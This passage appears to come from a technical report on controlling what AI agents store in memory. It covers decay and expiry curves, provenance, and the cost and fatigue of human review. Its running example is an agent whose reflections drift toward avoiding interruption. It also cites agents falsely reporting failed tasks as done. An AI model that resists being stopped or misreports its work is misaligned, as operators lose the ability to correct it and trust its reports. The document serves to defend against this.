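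Automated checking can also require little extra computation. MemGuard used about 4,500 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per task to verify and manage its memories. But its agents took fewer steps, so its total of 81,000 tokens was below ReasoningBank's 84,000 and only slightly above the 78,500 that an agent used without memory. Tasks took an average of 175 seconds with MemGuard, 184 with ReasoningBank and 164 without memory. The larger burden is on people's time if the program sends them as many cases as GovMem did.

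Strict requirements can also keep the agent from learning useful lessons. An agent that has deleted a backup should be able to store a warning after that one episode. General working habits are harder to support, because each episode provides only weak evidence for them. MemGuard's results suggest that an agent can still learn such lessons when it must cite a passage, but requiring several independent episodes for every reflection would probably prevent it from doing so.

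A developer could set the requirement according to what a reflection would change. One episode could be enough for a narrow fact about a tool, or for a warning that makes the agent more careful. A rule for all programming work could require several independent episodes. A statement about what the agent should pursue could require a message from a user or operator, no matter how many episodes the agent can cite. The migration agent could then store the first half of R1 for that version of the tool after one failure, and apply it more widely as it gathered more evidence. It could not store R3 until an operator asked for it.

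## Letting reflections fade or expire

Some unwanted reflections will get past checks on their wording and evidence. For example, a ban on self-descriptions would allow R4 ("uninterrupted operation is essential to reliable service"), and a verifier might accept its citations. A developer can still limit how long any reflection influences the agent. A time limit doesn't require a program to recognise an aim, so it can end the influence of some reflections that the filters miss. How well it works depends on when the time limit starts and what resets it.

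### Four ways to forget

With decay, the program lowers a reflection's rank as it ages, so the reflection appears in fewer prompts but stays in the store. With a fixed age limit, the program deletes a reflection a set time after the agent wrote it, and with a disuse limit, after a set time without retrieval. A periodic reset empties the whole store on a schedule.

Suppose the database migration agent writes two reflections on the same day. One is R3 ("I should make sure I am not interrupted"), which is general enough that the program retrieves it every week. The other is a lesson about an archiving job that runs every five weeks.

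| Method | R3, retrieved weekly | Lesson needed every five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Decay, with a clock that restarts on use | Stays near the top of the rankings | Sinks between uses but stays in the store |
| Deletion at 28 days old | Disappears on day 28 | Disappears on day 28, before its first use |
| Deletion after 28 days unused | Stays indefinitely | Disappears on day 28, before its first use |
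| Reset every 28 days | Disappears at the next reset | Disappears at the next reset |

The disuse limit gives the worst result here, because it keeps the aim and deletes the useful lesson. The fixed limit and the reset remove both. A reset also removes every paraphrase of R3 and every conclusion built on it, without anyone having to trace them, but it leaves anything the agent saved outside the store, such as a tool or a scheduled job.

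### The mathematics of decay

The simplest curve is exponential. A memory's weight w after time t is

w(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the decay rate. The half-life h is the time at which the weight reaches one half:

e^(−λh) = 1/2, so h = ln 2 / λ

Generative Agents uses this curve for its recency score. The program multiplies the score by 0.995 for every simulated hour since it last retrieved the record, so λ is −ln 0.995, or about 0.00501 per hour. The half-life is 0.693 / 0.00501, or about 138 hours (5.8 days). After 28 days without retrieval, the score falls to about 3 per cent.

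Such a record can still reach a prompt, because its importance and relevance scores do not fall with age. Each of the three scores ranges from 0 to 1, so a record that scores 1 on both importance and relevance gets 2 out of 3 even if its recency score is 0.

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, describe a memory in which important items decay more slowly. A memory's strength v after t days is

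v(t) = v(0) · e^(−λt^β), with λ = 0.1 · e^(−μI)

Here I is the memory's importance and μ sets how much importance slows the decay. The program keeps memories in two layers. The exponent β is 0.8 in the long-term layer, where decay slows over time, and 1.2 in the short-term layer, where it speeds up. At zero importance, the half-life is 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer. If μI were 1, the long-term half-life would rise to about 39 days. The program deletes a memory when its strength falls below a threshold or when it has gone unused for too long.

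Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a framework called SSGM, short for Stability and Safety-Governed Memory. It is a design on paper, with no experiments behind it. It uses a Weibull curve, which the researchers take from an earlier memory system:

w(t) = e^(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the last successful retrieval, η sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The program removes or archives a memory once its weight w falls below a freshness threshold. FadeMem's curve is in the same family, with β in place of κ. The table shows the weight for three shapes when η is 14 days.

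| Days since last retrieval | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 (exponential) | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 28 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

With κ at 3, the curve works almost like an expiry date. A developer might choose it because it is the strictest of the three for an unused memory. But if the program retrieves R3 every seven days, R3 never falls below 0.88, and this curve becomes the most lenient.

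### When use restarts the clock

Refresh on use tends to keep statements that match many tasks, whether or not they are true. Suppose the program retrieves R3 on 30 per cent of days and a narrow lesson on 3 per cent, with each day independent. The chance that R3 goes unused for a given 28 days is 0.7²⁸, or about 1 in 22,000. For the narrow lesson, it is 0.97²⁸, or about 43 per cent.

According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot deletes any stored fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. The timer "may reset" when Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry, but the documentation doesn't specify how often it resets in practice. The feature is still in public preview.

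Renewing an entry only after validation is safer than renewing it at every retrieval, at least for facts about a code repository. A fact that fails Copilot's citation check should not be renewed. The check on users' preferences is weaker, because Copilot judges for itself whether a preference still applies. It can also infer a preference that the user never stated, and it applies preferences in every repository where that user works. If Copilot wrongly inferred that a user never wants migrations interrupted, regular use could keep renewing that entry for as long as Copilot judged it valid. The user can view and delete such entries, but would first have to notice the mistake.

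In some designs, each use also slows later decay. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, measure age in turns of conversation. For ordinary facts, the decay rate is

λ = 0.05 · e^(−0.15k)

where k is the number of past retrievals. Each retrieval also restores the weight to 1. The program moves a fact out of its working tier when the weight falls below 0.1, which takes ln 10 / λ turns. A fact that the program has never retrieved lasts 46 turns, and one it has retrieved ten times lasts 206 turns after its latest use. By the same formula, a fact with twenty retrievals would last about 925. Even then, the program only moves the fact to an archive, which it searches for every query. That protects useful information from accidental loss, but it means decay alone never puts an aim out of reach.

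When Edogun and colleagues tested the system, they opened the store in read-only mode because, under this rule, their 1,985 test questions would have refreshed the facts they retrieved and changed the store during the test. An auditor who searches a store for unwanted aims should do the same. Otherwise the search could make any aims it finds last longer.

A developer can avoid most of these problems by treating a reflection's use and its confirmation as separate events. Retrieval shows only that the reflection resembled the current task. The program could restart the expiry period only when a new, independent episode supports the claim or a person approves it, and it could also set a maximum age. The agent's own work would then not extend R3, because what the agent ought to pursue cannot be confirmed from a log.

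### How importance can protect an aim

Keeping important memories longer seems sensible. A personal assistant, for example, should remember a user's allergy even if nobody mentions food for months. But the methods for estimating importance tend to favour broad statements, so this approach may also preserve standing self-aims, which are broad.

The model that rates importance in Generative Agents would probably score R4 above a note about where version 4.2 of the migration tool keeps its logs, because R4 sounds more significant. The rating measures how significant a sentence sounds, even when little evidence supports it.

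FadeMem scores a memory's importance by how relevant it is to recent work, how often the program has used it, and how new it is. Frequent use therefore raises importance, which slows decay and keeps the memory available for more use. In a 30-day simulation, 23 per cent of low-importance memories moved into the long-term layer because the program accessed them often. R3 could move there the same way, even if it began with a low score.

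Merging can make a memory last even longer. When FadeMem combines similar memories, the new one starts at least as strong as the strongest original and decays more slowly. Merging three memories cuts the decay rate by about half. If the program merged R2 ("I am an agent that always finishes its work"), R3 and R4, the combined statement could outlast all of them.

*Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) bases decay on the type of information instead. Its system, ScrubJay-MEM, is named after a bird that recovers stored worms before they rot but leaves peanuts until later. A language model estimates each memory's perishability π and the period τ over which it should be useful, and the memory's value then falls with time t as e^(−πt/τ). π is about 0.05 for stable knowledge and 0.9 for passing details, so with the same τ, the former lasts about 18 times as long.

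These rates suit true statements. "The billing database is busy this afternoon" should fade faster than a fact about how databases work. But R4 is worded like stable knowledge, so the model would probably assign it a slow rate. ScrubJay-MEM also keeps low-value memories that have strong links to others, and R4 might be linked to every note about interruptions, uptime or failed jobs.

Edogun and colleagues go further and exempt facts about the user's identity from decay, reasoning that such facts should not expire just because nobody has mentioned them lately. That is reasonable for the user's identity, but a developer who gave the agent's identity the same exemption would make R2 permanent.

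The developer could instead decide how long a memory lasts by how much authority its source has. A user's statement about an allergy would last until the user changed it, while the agent's own conclusions would expire however important they seemed. A high importance score could also trigger an earlier review, since a mistaken belief does more harm when the agent relies on it often.

### Reflections that outlive their sources

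A fixed age limit can fail if the agent uses an old reflection to write a new one. Suppose each reflection lasts 28 days:

| Day | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent writes R2 | Day 28 |
| 21 | A reflection step reads R2 and writes R3 | Day 49 |
| 42 | A reflection step reads R3 and writes R4 | Day 70 |

The program deletes R2 on time, but R2's influence lasts until day 70, and another round of summarising could extend it again. This happens whenever a program regularly summarises its store and dates each summary from the day it was written, even if the agent doesn't intend it.

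One remedy is for a new reflection to inherit the earliest expiry date among the reflections it draws on. R3 would then expire on day 28, before the reflection step on day 42 could use it to write R4. This rule is simple but harsh, because a sound lesson with ten sources would disappear along with the oldest. A gentler approach uses provenance links to find and recheck the dependent reflections:

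1. Before deleting a reflection, the program lists everything that cites it, directly or through other reflections.
2. It stops loading those reflections into prompts.
3. It checks each one against the original episodes, leaving out the deleted reflection.
4. It restores those that still have enough support, with dates based on the episodes, and deletes the rest.

The urgency of the check should depend on why the source was deleted. If it expired from age, its conclusions may still be sound, and the program could keep using low-risk ones while it checks them. If a person deleted R2 because it was false, the program should withhold R3 immediately. In Tallam's experiment, much of an agent's changed style remained after its original self-description came back, which is another reason not to assume that removing a statement removes its effects.

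SSGM's permanent log of raw observations would help with these checks. Lam and colleagues propose keeping it alongside the memory that the agent can revise, and having the program periodically correct that memory against the log. They argue that errors from repeated summarising can then build up only between corrections, not for as long as the agent runs. This depends on each correction working well, which is difficult when the error is an unjustified "should" rather than a mistaken fact.

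A permanent log can also undo expiry. If the three failed migrations remain available, the next reflection step could read them and write R3 again. The developer could keep old episodes for checking existing claims but exclude them when the agent looks for new ones, though the agent might then miss patterns that appear only over many months. All of this is inferred from how the stores work, since there seems to be no experiment on deleting a reflection's dependents.

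### What forgetting does to performance

The studies of outdated memory measure whether agents complete tasks or answer questions correctly. None measures whether forgetting reduces aims the agent wasn't assigned, so their results mainly help estimate how much an expiry rule would hurt performance.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services and changed one detail of how each worked. In one calendar, for example, they renamed the "attendees" field to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored that field, so an agent could create a meeting with no participants and receive no error. Six models attempted tasks with no experience, with experience of the current version, or with experience of the other version.

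| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Agents with experience largely stopped consulting the documentation. At most 6 per cent looked something up before making their first change, even when their experience was out of date. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, they told the user that the task was done.

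These figures give a rough estimate of when forgetting improves an agent's chance of success. Let p be the chance that the service has changed. With incomplete documentation, an agent that keeps its experience succeeds 100 − 77p per cent of the time, and one that has forgotten it succeeds 63 per cent of the time. The two rates are equal when p is 37/77, or about 48 per cent, so keeping the experience is better unless a change is about as likely as not. With complete documentation, relearning is easier, and the two rates are equal when p is about 24 per cent, even using the figures least favourable to forgetting (88 and 49 per cent).

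The estimate applies to small services with a single silent change, where the experience was still in the conversation. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it remained in the conversation, but by only 20 to 30 points when the agent had stored it in a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script. Success after a change also fell with more experience, from 46 per cent with one earlier task to 26 per cent with ten.

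A lesson about a tool becomes outdated when the tool changes, and a 28-day limit could leave it in use for weeks afterwards. The program should therefore withdraw such lessons when it detects a new version. Labeling lessons with the tool's version seems to do little on its own. When Xu and colleagues recorded the version in the memory file, the loss from outdated experience shrank only from 27 to 20 points. Ordinary code can instead compare the versions and keep the old lesson out of the prompt.

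If the agent cannot detect the change, it can still check its results. When documentation was incomplete, instructing the agent to read back what the service had stored raised its success rate from 23 to 69 per cent after a change. With this instruction, the agent made 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent with valid experience.

Replacing an old memory when newer information exists usually works better than keeping both. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents facts that changed between sessions, such as an agreed refund. Across three models and three kinds of work, agents succeeded in 30 to 95 per cent of these tasks when their memory kept both the old and new versions, and in 70 to 100 per cent when the new version overwrote the old one.

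The researchers also added outdated records to the memories of customer-service agents. At the higher of two contamination rates, success fell by 25 points for a memory that combined stored facts with retrieved records. It fell by 20 points for the fact store alone, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without any memory, agents in the initial study completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions, which gives some idea of how much a full reset would hurt performance. Saving money is a poor reason to delete useful facts, since the fact store raised the average cost per session on the simplest customer-service tasks only from $0.00046 to $0.00066.

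Overwriting would help with R1 ("migrations fail when interrupted, so save progress every ten minutes") if a new version of the tool could resume interrupted jobs. It would do little about R3, because overwriting requires a newer statement on the same subject, and ordinary work is unlikely to produce one saying the agent should allow interruptions.

A program can also delete memories that lead to poor results. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents tended to repeat what they had done on similar past tasks, including their mistakes. An agent that answered questions about hospital records was right 16.9 per cent of the time with 100 fixed examples and 13.0 per cent when it stored every attempt. When it stored only attempts that matched a known correct answer, accuracy rose to 38.9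 per cent.

Xiong and colleagues then combined selective storage with the deletion of records that agents rarely retrieved or that had led to poor results. On average, the agents performed ten percentage points better than when they stored everything. Selective storage accounts for part of that gain, so deletion alone probably adds less. This method might also keep R3 in memory, if avoiding interruptions helps the agent finish more migrations.

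The evidence for gradual decay is weaker. Wei and colleagues report that FadeMem retained 82.1 per cent of critical facts over 30 simulated days while using 55 per cent of the storage, compared with 78.4 per cent for the best competing system with full storage. But FadeMem also merges memories and resolves conflicts between them, and the researchers did not isolate the effect of forgetting. Removing the merging step cut FadeMem's score on one set of questions about long conversations by more than half.

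Bhandari and colleagues did run ScrubJay-MEM without decay. Its accuracy on 1,320 questions fell from 37.1 to 35.8 per cent, a difference of about 17 questions, and its ability to recognise outdated information stayed at 82.3 per cent. They put more weight on a score for how well a system handles a delay it was not calibrated on, which fell from 0.108 to 0.019. They describe a positive score as good generalization. However, their formula adds the accuracies at the two neighbouring delays and subtracts twice the accuracy at the new one:

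score = accuracy(short) + accuracy(long) − 2 × accuracy(new)

With the formula as printed, a positive score means the system did worse at the new delay than the average of its neighbours, so removing decay would have improved the result. Either the formula or the interpretation has the wrong sign, and the score is weak evidence for decay until that is settled.

In the same test, when a language model answered from retrieved memories, adding each memory's age and some guidance on which kinds of information go out of date raised accuracy from 62.7 to 67.2 per cent. A developer could therefore take the simpler step of showing each reflection's date in the prompt, as well as deleting old reflections. Bhandari and colleagues also found that decay worsened performance on tasks where the agent needed to see old facts alongside their replacements.

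The two-tier memory also has mixed results. Edogun and colleagues compared it with a system that searched the original transcripts, using the same questions and models. In the four categories that comparable studies report, the two-tier memory answered 71.4 per cent of questions correctly and the transcript search answered 64.6 per cent. The two-tier memory's prompts also contained 34 per cent less retrieved text. With a fifth category included, its lead in accuracy shrank to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

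Most of that lead came from questions about time, because the program converted phrases such as "two weekends ago" into dates when it stored them. Decay contributed little. Using it to rank memories lowered the share of answers the system could reach by 5.3 points, so the researchers left decay out of the ranking.

### Lifetimes for the four reflections

No single limit suits all four reflections. Nobody has tested the lifetimes below, and the right number of days would depend on how often the agent runs migrations.

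| Reflection | Lifetime | What can extend it | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Until the tool's version changes, or 90 days | A test on a copy of the database, or a new failure with the same cause | One test, or one failed migration |
| R2 | The current episode | Nothing | None, because the program can count results from the logs |
| R3 | The current episode, or one job if an operator asked for it | A new instruction from an operator | An operator repeats a sentence |
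| R4 | Seven days from its oldest source | Approval by a person | Perhaps some badly timed jobs |

Losing R1 would do the most damage. If the agent no longer saves progress and someone interrupts a six-hour migration halfway through, the agent loses three hours of work instead of ten minutes at most. The program should therefore archive R1 when the version changes and schedule a test, so that the agent doesn't have to learn from another real failure. Saving progress takes little effort and does no harm, so the agent could keep doing it until the test is finished.

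R2 and R3 contain nothing that the agent needs to relearn from experience. The count that replaces R2 can cover the latest 30 days and update automatically. If an operator tells the agent to let nothing interrupt tonight's migration, the program can attach that instruction to the job and remove it when the job ends.

Expiry is most useful for R4, since the other safeguards are least likely to stop it. A week gives the agent time to use the sound parts of R4, such as a preference for running migrations at quiet hours. If that preference proves useful, an operator can add a scheduling rule to the agent's instructions without implying, as R4 does, that an interruption is a kind of failure.

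A short lifetime also reduces the number of unwanted notes in the store at once. In the earlier illustration of Mallen's argument, one session in a thousand wrote such a note, and after 5,000 sessions the store was about 99 per cent likely to contain one. If the agent runs 20 sessions a day and notes have a fixed limit of 28 days, only those from the latest 560 sessions can remain, and the chance falls to about 43 per cent. With a seven-day limit, it is about 13 per cent. These figures assume that no session copies an old note into a new one and that no note's time limit restarts.

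The agent might also write R4 again every week after similar failures. The program could keep a record of expired reflections that the agent can't see and compare new reflections with it. If R4 came back a third time, the program could hold it and ask a person whether it contains a useful lesson.

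## Reviewing reflections before and after they are stored

A human reviewer can spot an aim that the filters missed and that hasn't yet expired. Developers can organise this review in four ways, which differ in what happens to R3 ("I should make sure I am not interrupted") before anyone reads it.

| Form of review | R3 before anyone reads it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before storage | Cannot affect later sessions | Useful lessons wait too, and people may approve out of habit |
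| Later inspection with deletion | Affects every session that retrieves it | Nobody has to look |
| Random sampling | Affects sessions unless the sample happens to include it | Misses most individual entries |
| Review of flagged entries only | Waits if the program flags it, and otherwise takes effect | Depends on the filter that does the flagging |

Approving entries before storing them offers the strongest protection. An entry that never reaches a prompt can't shape other memories, whereas deleting one later may leave much of its effect in place, as Tallam's test of a restored self-description suggests. But waiting for approval delays the use of new entries. If the database migration agent writes R1 ("migrations fail when interrupted, so save progress every ten minutes") on Monday and nobody approves it until Wednesday, Tuesday's migrations run without it.

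### Holding an entry for approval

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes a common format for memory operations, with software that can hold an entry until a person approves it:

1. The agent proposes a new entry.
2. The program saves the entry with a marker that hides it from every memory search.
3. The program compares the proposal with the current store and shows a reviewer the difference, along with a reason if the request included one.
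4. The reviewer approves the entry, rejects it, or reconciles it with what is already there, for example by merging it with an existing entry.
5. If the reviewer approves, the program removes the marker, and later sessions can retrieve the entry. A log records the decision and who made it.

Merges and deletions can go through the same process. This is useful because a merge can turn several narrow claims into a broad one without new evidence.

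Approval is off by default, so an entry goes straight into the store unless the request or a policy rule calls for review. A developer should rely on a rule enforced by ordinary code, because an agent that chose which of its own entries needed approval could leave R3 off the list.

The software passed its test of pending entries with all five storage systems that Munirathinam tried. That shows the holding mechanism works, but there is no evidence yet on how well people judge the entries. Munirathinam plans a study with 10 to 20 operators. It will mainly measure how long review takes, so it may reveal little about how many bad entries the reviewers catch.

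### Inspection and deletion in coding tools

Current coding tools mostly let people inspect memories after the agent has saved them. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot's memory is on by default. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that users can view and delete their own preferences on GitHub, but only a repository's administrators can delete the facts stored about it. A programmer who can change the code and whose sessions can add facts to the shared memory may therefore be unable to remove a bad fact. If someone asks the agent to forget an entry, the agent only votes it down and doesn't delete it.

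Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also saves notes by default. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes them as plain text files that the user can open, edit or delete at any time. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file, whichever is less, into every session. The agent opens the other files only when it needs them, so a user who checks only the main file could miss an aim saved in another.

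As of May 2026, memory was off by default in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Once a user turns it on, Codex updates the memory files in the background after a session has been idle for a while. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the files include supporting evidence from earlier sessions, which should help a reviewer. But OpenAI advises users not to rely on editing the files by hand as their main way to control memory. Users can instead stop a particular session from contributing to memory or from using it.

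These controls help someone who already suspects a problem. If nobody does, R3 could remain in place until someone opens the right file.

Microsoft also recommends a stricter process for knowledge that a whole team will depend on. Someone checks the memory against the code, moves it into a project document or instruction file, puts the change through the team's normal review, and updates or removes the original memory. The agent's notes stay provisional, and people review only the ones they want to make permanent. This process would suit R1, which an engineer could test before adding it to the migration instructions.

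Deletion is harder when an entry mixes a useful fact with an unwanted instruction. Munirathinam compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 planted harmful entries. Methods scored higher for removing harmful entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the harmful ones from returning. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. The best method, which deleted entries from untrusted sources, scored 0.64 out of 1, while scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in a legitimate entry from a trusted source without deleting the rest of the store.

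Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the software, and the harmful entries simulated an attack. Even so, the difficult case resembles a reflection such as "migrations fail when interrupted, so make sure nobody interrupts them". That reflection comes from the agent itself, which the developer normally trusts, and its first half is worth keeping, so a reviewer needs to be able to edit it as well as delete it.

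### Reviewing a reorganised memory

Some agents periodically reorganise their whole memory. Anthropic offers this as a research preview called dreaming, in which a model reads a memory store along with 1 to 100 past sessions. The model then merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. This is a natural time for review, because conclusions drawn from many sessions are added at once.

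Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes before they take effect. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process writes its results to a separate store and never changes the original. A developer can inspect the new store, then attach it to future sessions or discard it. The transcript of the process remains available, so the developer can see what the model read and wrote.

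This makes a bad result easy to reject, but a reviewer has to check the whole store at once. R4 ("uninterrupted operation is essential to reliable service") might be one new line among hundreds of tidied ones. The developer could use ordinary code to compare the two stores and list only the entries whose meaning might have changed, with new general rules at the top.

Developers can also instruct the process, for example, to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. Telling it to leave out statements about the agent might leave fewer entries to review. Rejecting every reorganisation would give up a large benefit if dreaming helps as much as its early users report. Anthropic says that task completion rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal software company, but gives no details of the tests.

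### How much time review takes

The settings in Generative Agents give a rough idea of the workload. Park and colleagues had each character reflect two or three times a day, choose three questions each time and draw five conclusions per question:

2 × 3 × 5 = 30 conclusions a day, or 3 × 3 × 5 = 45

If a reviewer spends one minute on each conclusion, one agent creates 30 to 45 minutes of work a day, and a thousand agents create 500 to 750 hours. If each person reviews for six hours a day, that would take 83 to 125 people.

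A developer could ask people to review only new general rules and self-characterizations. The figures in the table are based on a guess that these make up 10 per cent of conclusions, and on five minutes for each careful review, including the source episodes.

| What people review, for 1,000 agents | Entries a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conclusion, quickly | 30,000–45,000 | 1 | 500–750 |
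| New rules and self-characterizations, quickly | 3,000–4,500 | 1 | 50–75 |
| New rules and self-characterizations, with sources | 3,000–4,500 | 5 | 250–375 |
| Random 1 per cent of all conclusions, with sources | 300–450 | 5 | 25–37.5 |

Reviewing fewer conclusions cuts the work by nine-tenths, but checking their sources brings half of it back. If more than 20 per cent of conclusions need a five-minute review, the narrower system takes longer than a one-minute look at every conclusion. A filter can easily exceed that share. GovMem was meant to settle cases automatically, but it still sent 69 per cent of its candidates to a person.

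An agent doing ordinary work might write far fewer reflections than these simulated characters. A thousand agents with similar jobs would also write many near-duplicates. A program could group these so that a person reads one version from each group. The reviewer should still approve that version only for the agents and tasks whose records support it.

Sampling takes the least time, but a 1 per cent sample has only a 1 per cent chance of including any particular entry. Sampling is better at catching widespread problems. If 200 agents each write a version of R3, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The developer could then search for the others and correct the reflection prompt that produced them.

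Reviewers can also test the filter by sampling entries it did not flag. If they read 300 chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unflagged entries are bad, provided they can recognise a bad entry. With 27,000 to 40,500 unflagged entries a day, that could still mean hundreds of bad ones a day.

### Approving out of habit

All these estimates assume that reviewers pay attention. Coding agents provide some evidence on this, because many ask a person for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop looking closely at what they approve.

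Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

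Someone reviewing one memory a minute would reach 50 within an hour. If the results carried over exactly, a tired reviewer would then approve about 19 of every 20 unwanted aims.

These results probably don't carry over exactly to memory review. The testers were trying to finish a coding job, and each prompt interrupted them. Someone whose only task is to review memories may concentrate better. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. But a dangerous command is often easier to recognise than R4, which reads like sensible advice. Nobody appears to have measured approval rates for memories, so a developer who depends on human review should measure them, for example by adding known bad entries to the review queue, keeping them out of the real store, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

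People may also pay more attention to larger and less frequent decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Some will have done so because they preferred another approach, not because they were concerned about safety. Still, a weekly review of a few important changes may work better than a prompt for every new memory.

Habitual approval is particularly risky when software learns from it. Memorywire has an optional feature that starts allowing a kind of entry automatically after a reviewer has approved it enough times. Suppose the program requires ten approvals in a row, and a reviewer approves 97 per cent of entries regardless of their content. The chance of ten straight approvals is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. The program could soon stop sending self-characterizations for review because a reviewer approved ten of them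 without reading them.

An automated reviewer doesn't tire, and Anthropic's own classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment. However, Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission prompts with that classifier. Memories may also be harder to judge than commands. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that an automated auditor reduced the carry-over of misaligned goals between sessions but did not end it. A developer could use a model to decide which entries people should read first, while still sampling the entries the model passes.

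### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only the text of R4 has to judge it by whether it sounds reasonable, and it does. Ding and colleagues suggest examining the authority, scope, source, openness to change, reversibility and role (such as evidence, a preference or a policy) of anything an agent stores. A review screen for R4 could present most of these properties as plain questions. The details here are invented.

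| Question | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | Extracts from the logs of three failed migrations, with links to the full records |
| How has the wording changed? | "Interruptions made three migrations fail", then "uninterrupted operation matters to the service", then R4 |
| Who asked for it? | Nobody, because it is the agent's own conclusion |
| Which tasks will it affect? | 46 of last month's 200 tasks, including three in which an operator told the agent to stop |
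| What else depends on it? | Two later reflections that cite it |

The earlier wording exposes gradual exaggeration, which a comparison with the current store can miss because it may show only the latest step.

The program can find the affected tasks by running its normal memory search on last month's tasks and listing those for which the search retrieves the entry. For a risky entry, an engineer could also show the reviewer how copies of the agent with and without the entry respond to a stop command.

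The screen should show the evidence for an entry separately from who asked for it, because a reviewer who has just read about three genuine failures may sympathise with R3.

### How a reviewer might judge the four reflections

| Reflection | Seeing only the sentence | Seeing its sources and effects |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Approve, because it is practical and low-risk | Approve the cause for the migration tool involved, and mark the advice as untested |
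| R2: "I am an agent that always finishes its work" | Possibly approve, because it sounds like a good quality | Reject, because the records show three unfinished jobs |
| R3 | Uncertain, because an operator may have asked for it | Reject, because nobody did |
| R4 | Probably approve, because it reads like ordinary operations advice | Send it back, because three failures don't show that uninterrupted operation is essential |

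The sources matter least for R1, which a reviewer could safely approve for migrations without opening the logs. The sources would mainly help the reviewer decide how widely R1 should apply, for instance by showing that all three failures involved the same version of the tool.

R2 shows the clearest change from approval to rejection, because it conflicts with the logs. The deciding evidence on R3 is the record of who asked for it.

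R4 needs the most review time, because the reviewer has to decide whether any of it is worth keeping. A reasonable replacement would be "three migrations failed after interruptions when there was no saved progress", limited to migration jobs. This version keeps the warning but gives the agent less reason to resist an operator who wants it to stop.
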